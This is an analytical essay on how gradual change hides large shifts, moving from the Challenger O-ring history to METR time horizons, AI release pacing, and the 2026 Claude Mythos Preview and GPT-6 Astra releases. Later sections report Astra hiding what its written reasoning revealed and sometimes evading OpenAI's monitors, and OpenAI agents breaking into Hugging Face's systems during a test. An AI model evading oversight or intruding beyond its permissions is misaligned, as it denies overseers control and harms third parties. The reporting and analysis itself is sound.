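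Yes-or-no markers also lose information, as Jennifer Marlon of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication mentioned to Grist. If two towns' winters both warm by 3°C, one town's from −8°C to −5°C and the other's from −2°C to 1°C, the colder town keeps its ice every year and looks unaffected, while the other loses its skating. Once a lake has stopped freezing, its chart cannot show further warming. A marker is therefore safest when shown with the continuous measurement, and more convincing if chosen before the results were known.

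### When damage became acceptable

NASA held formal reviews before every shuttle flight, but its standard for acceptable damage still shifted. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights showed that it did, they increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

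| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The top-level review for the next flight did not mention it |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings had burned | An analysis put the worst possible burn at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, so flights continued |
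| January 1985 | Gas had passed a primary ring, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | NASA's booster manager imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |

The burn found after the April 1985 flight was almost twice the maximum the analysis had allowed. A launch constraint was supposed to hold up flights until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, told the Commission that in practice the constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". He waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight, which went ahead without any record of a waiver. He agreed when a member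 of the Commission suggested that the criteria for flying had loosened as the damage increased.

NASA's reporting system similarly continued to track only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights, so a fault that recurred often enough could stop being tracked. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight becomes a reason to relax the standard for the next.

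A safe flight is only weak evidence of safety. Challenger's last launch was the programme's twenty-fifth. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 per cent chance of the first 24 all succeeding. Challenger launched with its booster joints at about 31°F, and managers could have learned more about the risk from the full flight record. The night before, they looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have found damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above but on all four at 63°F or below.

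The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). An organisation departs from its own standard, nothing terrible follows, and the departure becomes part of the standard by which people judge the next one. In her account, managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the earlier ones. She rejects the idea that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. The Commission was harsher, and found that NASA and Thiokol had failed to respond adequately to internal warnings.

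The people closest to the O-rings remembered the original expectation and saw the damage. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that a failure could cost lives, and his colleague Robert Ebeling told other engineers that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem. Ignorance played a larger part higher up, since nobody told NASA's senior levels about the launch constraint. The April 1985 damage was a large jump rather than a small step, but the review process accepted it as it had accepted the other damage. This is only one case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster. Organisations also accept many minor faults that never hurt anyone.

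### Changes too small to fight over

People can also see a change clearly, dislike it and still let it pass. The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, calls this small change tolerance. He introduces it with the boiling frog, but says he has not checked how real frogs behave. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, part of a blog version of the article, gives the example of a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban alone would much affect gun rights or gun crime. Most voters would say they don't much care. They have little time for politics and prefer to spend it on large questions, so on small ones they tend to go along with politicians, newspapers or interest groups they usually trust. This is sensible for each question on its own, but it means that a series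 of small changes may never get the scrutiny that a single large one would.

News coverage can make this worse. Reporters like stories that are large or new, and the sixth or seventh step in a series is neither. Volokh points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* that opponents who fight hard over a minor measure can seem rigid or petty, so those who think of themselves as moderate hold back. If the measure's supporters don't mind seeming extreme, they win by default. Legislators also give way more readily on small matters in exchange for something they want elsewhere.

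Judges do something similar when they soften an opinion's wording to persuade a colleague to join it. They also face a problem close to the sorites argument. Legal rules are often vague at the edges, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* observes, and small steps can carry a precedent beyond its original terms. If each court compares its case with the most recent decision instead of the original rule, a series of modest extensions can lead to a result that the first court would have rejected.

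Volokh supports this with argument and examples, not measurements, and he calls the mechanism plausible but far from certain. He also describes cases where small steps meet more resistance. If some voters oppose any tax rise, a government that wants to go from 20 to 40 per cent may do better with one big fight than with ten fights over 2 points each. Intense opposition can therefore defeat a strategy of small steps, which relies on opposition too mild for people to act on.

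### How far the findings carry over to AI

All of this research concerns fish, birds, weather, rockets and laws, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork. Generational amnesia probably explains little so far, because most adults who use today's models can remember a time before them. The weather research is harder to apply. If people judged AI by what it could do two to eight years ago, new models would look astonishing, so a baseline that made each release seem ordinary would have to be much more recent. It could be, because people may use an AI model every day, whereas a particular week of the year comes only once a year, and familiarity may depend more on the number of encounters than on the time that has passed. Moore and colleagues' data cannot show whether it does. People may also change what they count as AI once a task becomes routine, which would move the standard further.

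The shuttle may be the closest comparison, since AI developers also review each new system before release and can compare it with their own earlier systems. A reviewer who asks only whether a new model's behaviour falls within past experience is using Mulloy's test, and will miss the same things he did. A threshold set in advance can prevent this, but only if people keep to it. NASA had the flight history and a formal constraint, but it also needed a rule that the person responsible for the boosters could not waive alone.

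## From GPT-4 to the models of 2026: why each release looks small

People usually compare a new AI model with the one they used before. How much better the new model seems depends partly on how old the previous one is, and therefore on how often companies release models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured models from 2019 to 2026, which makes this effect easy to see.

### How METR measures a model

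A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is

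p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A curve through those two points has a b of about 0.8 and gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The horizon is one point on this curve, so a model can sometimes complete much longer tasks. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

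The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check their results. Much paid work is different, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The people METR hires also know less about each task than someone doing similar work as their job, so they probably take longer.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon | Version of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds | Original |
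| GPT-3 | 2020 | About 9 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes | Original |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | Original |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Version 1.1, after a correction |
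| Claude Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Version 1.1, beyond its reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | About a working week | New, longer tasks |

xAI makes Grok, Anthropic makes Claude, and OpenAI makes the other models. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The Astra figure is the least direct, because Faisal (2026) took it from a report in The Information for *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

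### Where the measurements become unreliable

Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR began to have too few hard tasks to test the best models. Version 1.1, in January 2026, raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12.

Even the larger set was soon too easy. METR needs enough tasks on which a model often fails to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. Only 19 software engineering tasks in the set had an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.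 In November 2026 it introduced much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but most of the human times for the new set are estimates. The last row of the table is therefore only loosely comparable with the others.

The long-run trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

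A tenfold increase in the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon falls in this flat stretch, so some of the growth just after GPT-4 looks more impressive in the table than it was.

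In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any existing scale can show whether a release is a big leap or a small increment. That would require a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is on a thermometer, and AI has none. If that is right, calling a release a minor update is no better justified than calling it a breakthrough. Time horizons can still show how the choice of comparison changes the answer, but a time horizon 16 times as long does not mean a model is 16 times as capable.

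### The gap between releases

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizons of two leading models released t months apart differ by a factor of 2^(t/7). For models two months apart, the factor is 2^(2/7), or about 1.2. After fourteen such steps, or 28 months, it is 2^4, or 16.

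A company could therefore present the same progress as one dramatic release or as fourteen modest ones. Frequent releases also make a change of pace hard to notice. Faisal gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the older figure. At that rate, models two months apart differ by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.2, which a casual user might miss, but models 28 months apart differ by a factor of about 220 instead of 16.

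GPT-5's time horizon was 1.2 times that of Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, and 1.5 times that of o3, which came out four months earlier. It was about 27 times that of GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. The difference from Grok 4 is within the uncertainty of the method, since METR researchers have published figures of both 92 and 110 minutes for o3, which also differ by a factor of 1.2.

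The research institute Epoch AI made a similar comparison in August 2025 using benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It concluded that GPT-5 was a major leap from GPT-4, just as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. Many people were still disappointed with GPT-5. OpenAI had released several strong models in between, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so its regular customers had already seen much of the improvement. The name may have added to the disappointment, because people expected another jump like the one to GPT-4. Some complaints had little to do with capability, such as those about OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4o, which it soon reversed.

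Informed observers had also expected more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. No very large jump came. Yet Greenblatt estimated that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so progress was speeding up while people complained that it had slowed.

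### The case for small steps

OpenAI defended gradual release in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, to arrive in a single transforming moment, but it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It connected the earlier view with its caution over GPT-2 in 2019, when it at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, it argued, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under this policy, called *iterative deployment*, a developer releases successive models, studies how people use and misuse them, and gives society time to adapt.

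There are good reasons to release models in small steps. Millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss, and it is better to find them in a weaker model than in a stronger one. A developer that waited 28 months and then released a model with a horizon 16 times as long would make the change obvious, but would also leave everyone else with no practice in handling it.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's account of GPT-2. He said OpenAI had released that model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, so its cautious approach in 2019 was already iterative deployment. He also thought OpenAI's statement put the burden of proof on people with safety concerns, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone slowed down. The burden falls on them because continued release is treated as the status quo.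 But a developer can release models gradually and still accept the burden of showing that each one is safe.

The policy also depends on learning from one model before the next arrives. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and in May 2026 it had no figures for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Harms such as lost skills or slow changes in employment take much longer to measure. A slower pace helps with these harms, as does a willingness to stop when the evidence is late. Smaller steps do not help if they also come closer together, because the total change in a year is the same.

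Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, give a different reason for thinking that no release will be a turning point. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had immediate effects and whose builders could see at once that they had succeeded. AI changes an economy only after people develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, or what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. A model that could run a company has no power over one until somebody puts it in charge. They conclude that an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

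Narayanan and Kapoor cite the reaction to o3 as evidence. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while others saw marginal improvement at best. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between a capable model and a useful product varies greatly between kinds of work.

Their argument is most convincing for the economy as a whole and weaker for harms that don't need wide adoption, such as a small group using a model to attack computer networks. They also accept that self-improving AI might have some abrupt effects, and they want early warning systems for them. Looking at power instead of capability doesn't remove the sorites problem either. A firm may let a model read its email, then answer it, then pay invoices, and each new permission can look like a minor extension of the last.

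### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

The main reply to this case is that gradual growth in one quantity can cause a sudden change in another. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates this with nuclear fission. In a chain reaction, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.99 leaves fewer than one on average after 1,000 generations, while a factor of 1.01 leaves about 21 million. Adding a little more uranium can raise the factor from 0.99 to 1.01.

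This fits AI only if there is a similar feedback loop, and the obvious candidate is AI that helps build better AI. The loop would run away if each improvement led to at least one more of the same size. It would fade if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them, or if shortages of computing power or experimental data held it back. Nobody has measured the equivalent of the multiplication factor well enough to rule out either result.

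Fission also offers some support for small steps. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they pulled out a control rod a little at a time and measured the neutrons after each move. This was safe because they could predict from theory roughly where the threshold was, and they could push the rod back in. AI developers have no such theory, and they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

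*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* also compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger but have much the same parts, and they reached that size gradually, yet only humans have gone to the moon. This shows that a modest change in the brain can go with an enormous difference in what a species achieves. It is harder to say which change mattered. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2, but the gap in ability between them was not comparable to the one between humans and chimpanzees, so size alone is a poor guide for AI. The supplement says nobody knows where such a threshold would be or how close AI is to it.

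Horses are another popular comparison. Engines had been improving for two centuries by 1920, when the United States still had about 25 million horses and mules. By 1960 it had about 3 million. A farmer has little reason to keep horses once a tractor is cheaper, so steady improvement in engines can lead to horses being replaced quite fast. Even so, the change took 40 years, which is about the pace that Narayanan and Kapoor expect of AI. The improvement also wasn't one smooth trend, since the steam engines of the eighteenth century led to railways, and the engines that replaced the horse were mostly petrol and diesel. The example is good evidence that replacement can follow a long period of no visible effect, but poor evidence that it happens too fast for people to respond.

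Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, are the closest comparison because they use the same technology. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes 13 per cent of such jobs. At 99 per cent it finishes 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. Programmers would have to redo most of the work of the 98 per cent agent but could leave the 99.9 per cent agent largely alone. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can fix some of their own mistakes. But many programmers described a change of this kind around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, an ordinary successor with about twice GPT-5's time horizon.

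The change did not reach all work at once. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam calculates that time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI and 41 times shorter inside Google than METR's chart suggests. These ratios are rough because they depend on extrapolating METR's results from another index, but their direction agrees with OpenAI's finding.

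If each kind of work has its own threshold, many abrupt changes at different dates can add up to a fairly smooth change in the economy. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of economic effects. It is less reassuring about danger, because one ability may be enough to cause a disaster even if AI is still bad at other tasks, such as booking travel.

Progress toward some thresholds is visible before a model crosses them. In November 2026 METR reported that it had asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A yes-or-no measure would show no progress. But METR's graded ratings had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

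### When a solved task stops counting as intelligence

People may also overlook progress because they change their minds about what counts as intelligence. Chess was once a standard example of a task that needs it. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many people decided that winning at chess had only taken fast calculation. Computer scientists call this habit the *AI effect*. One of them, Larry Tesler, is usually credited with saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

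Under that definition, machines can never get closer to intelligence. Suppose someone lists ten abilities that would show intelligence, and replaces each one with a harder one as soon as a machine acquires it. Machines score zero out of ten at the start and still score zero 20 years later, whatever they have learned in between. This is an unusual kind of shifting baseline, because the person may remember every earlier achievement but no longer think any of them matter.

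Sometimes the change of mind is justified. A chess program that can do nothing else showed that chess was a bad test of general ability. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers can build systems that pass without the humanlike understanding the test was meant to detect. It is more reasonable to drop a test after learning something about how a machine passed it than to drop it merely because a machine passed.

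Coverage of METR's latest results shows how easily attention shifts to whatever is newest. The headline of Faisal's article says AI can do a week's worth of human work and "Still Fails the Judgment Test". METR had good reason to add tasks that need judgement, since they bear on whether AI could take over AI research, and it kept the time horizon alongside them. But a reader who follows only the newest test will see models fail in 2026 much as they failed in 2019.

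Finding a point of departure does not require the word "intelligence". A model that can guide a novice through making a lethal pathogen needs safeguards even if everyone agrees it only matches patterns.

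## Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra: two releases treated as a break

Two developers interrupted their usual pattern of releases in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it might have reached the highest danger level in the company's safety policy. In both cases, the developer announced a point of departure, so outsiders did not have to search for one.

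### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Access was limited to members of Project Glasswing, and only for cybersecurity work. The members were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair their software first.

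Anthropic states in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. The company stopped even though its own thresholds did not require it to. That is to its credit, but a company can reverse such a decision without breaking any rule.

Anthropic also describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, meaning it behaved as its developers intended more reliably than earlier models did. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour higher than for those models, because a more capable model can do more damage in its rare lapses. Someone who checked only whether Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessor would have concluded that the risk had fallen.

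In *Claude Mythos*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Claude Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 might do, while Anthropic could point to a particular ability in its model and to flaws the model had already found.

### How large the jump was

The research group AI Impacts measures a technological discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress arrive at once. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a 2007 chess program that delivered a bit over five years of progress in one step. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps.

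Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this index to measure the jump to Mythos Preview. The essay reads the scores from Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. The score had been rising by 15.7 points a year, so a gain of 8 points equals about six months of earlier progress. The figure in the title comes instead from the slope Anthropic fitted from Opus 4.6 onwards, which is 67.4 points a year. That is 4.28 times the old rate, so two months at the new rate equal about 8.6 months at the old one. The steeper slope implies a rise of about 11 points rather than 8, and the essay acknowledges that the chart reading may be off.

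The choice of starting point affects the result even more. If the new slope begins one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the rate is only 1.86 times the old one, because the same jump is spread over more months.

METR's time horizons give a very different answer. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and according to Metavert its current estimate of the doubling time is about 129 days. The number of days of earlier progress is then

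129 × log₂(16/12) ≈ 54.

The two announcements were 61 days apart, so the time horizon shows no break at its lower bound. There may still have been one, because the true figure could be far higher. METR tested a version it labels "early", on tasks too easy to measure anything much above 16 hours.

The clearest evidence is in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

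| Measure | Earlier progress delivered in two months | Distance ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, read from the chart | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's index, from the fitted slopes | About 8.6 months | Between 6 and 7 months |
| METR's time horizon, at its lower bound | Just under 2 months | None |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | Not calculated | About 7 months (90 per cent interval 3 to 13) |

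Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at this. It could often turn a flaw into full control of a program, which earlier models could rarely do. It is less clear that it was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

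On AI Impacts' scale, the jump was worth between a few months and a year, which is small compared with the chess program of 2007 and tiny compared with a ten-year discontinuity. The scale's unit isn't fixed, but if it were, I would not take much comfort from the jump being small.

AI Impacts' measure compares a jump with the earlier pace of progress, so the faster a field moves, the bigger a jump has to be before it counts. At METR's doubling time, seven months of progress roughly triples the time horizon. Ten years would multiply it by about 330 million, from 12 hours to some two million years of full-time work. No release could pass a ten-year test, so we learn little when one fails it.

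Being seven months ahead of trend meant that people who defend software had seven months less to prepare than the trend had led them to expect.

Whether such a jump is likely to recur depends on its cause. If AI had sped up Anthropic's research, the next model might have jumped further still. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research, and the people involved told it in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped much. It concedes that it can't substantiate this publicly without revealing sensitive research, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend, or less than a month of progress, which is consistent with Anthropic's explanation. But Mythos Preview had too little time to contribute much to Opus 4.7, so this is weak evidence about later models.

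### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Astra's case began with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two capability thresholds for each kind of dangerous ability it covers. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm considerably worse, with severe harm defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Critical is therefore meant to mark a difference in kind, which is about as close as a company policy comes to defining a point of departure.

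In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attacks today, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets from start to finish.

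OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

The definition contains its own sorites series. If each model can break into one more well-defended system than the last, somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many". In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, which is much like OpenAI's first condition. So Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at this level, may not have been the first to qualify for it.

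### From a suspicion to a release in 27 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

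Acting when a developer "cannot rule out" a crossing is a sensible way to handle a vague threshold. OpenAI counted unclear cases as crossings rather than waiting until everyone agreed that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. Shortly before, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring also required substantial computing power, about a fifth as much as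 the activity it monitored.

Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, so whether this was the halt in the framework depends on what counts as development. It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done about Astra without the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The assessment combined automated tests with expert-led ones, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software and built working attacks from them. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards strong enough for release. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added systems to stop unauthorised actions, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires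 stronger guardrails* (2026) noted that the Critical level had until then been theoretical.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the finding. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

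Five of the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four report improvements, such as greater resistance to attempts to trick the model. The fifth reports that Astra was harder to monitor. It was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly under instruction, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, and an improvement on Sol, a model at the High level, does not establish that the safeguards are adequate for a model at the Critical level.

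### Whether the breaks lasted

Anthropic planned to sell Mythos Preview only to Glasswing participants after the research preview ended, but it hoped to offer models of the same class widely. When it expanded its partner programme, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a wide release. On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, it released one model under two names. According to the unofficial guide mythos.one, Claude Fable 5 went on general sale and passed risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while Claude Mythos 5 was only for approved users.

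Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview. That was an ordinary step for anyone comparing the two, but most customers had never been able to use Mythos Preview and were comparing Mythos 5 with Opus.

The US government also intervened, limiting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then lifting the limits. The Pentagon kept its own ban on Mythos and affirmed it on the day of Astra's release, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Developers kept releasing stronger models in the meantime. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, and Hong's test of office work later in the year used Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

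So the capability became normal within months, and so did some of the precautions. Before April, a new Claude model usually went to every customer in the same form. In October, Anthropic set up three standing levels of access to advanced cyber abilities for security professionals, covering current and future models. This turned an exception for one model into a routine procedure. With the shuttle's O-rings, by contrast, managers kept the launch constraint on paper and waived it for each flight.

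One weakness of OpenAI's framework is that Critical is its top level, so a later model could be far better at hacking than Astra without crossing another cybersecurity threshold. The safeguards for Critical models would still apply, but no new threshold would prompt a review of whether they were still enough. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, and a revision could add a further level or require fresh justification after a set amount of progress.

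### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would produce shared agreement that it was time to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He thought there might be signs that AGI was close, but that people would always be able to dispute what they meant. Inventors have also misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903.

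In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts agreed that groups can be slow to react to an unclear danger, but doubted that they need an alarm. People have acted on other large risks without one, and worry can become respectable gradually, as evidence builds up and more people say what they think.

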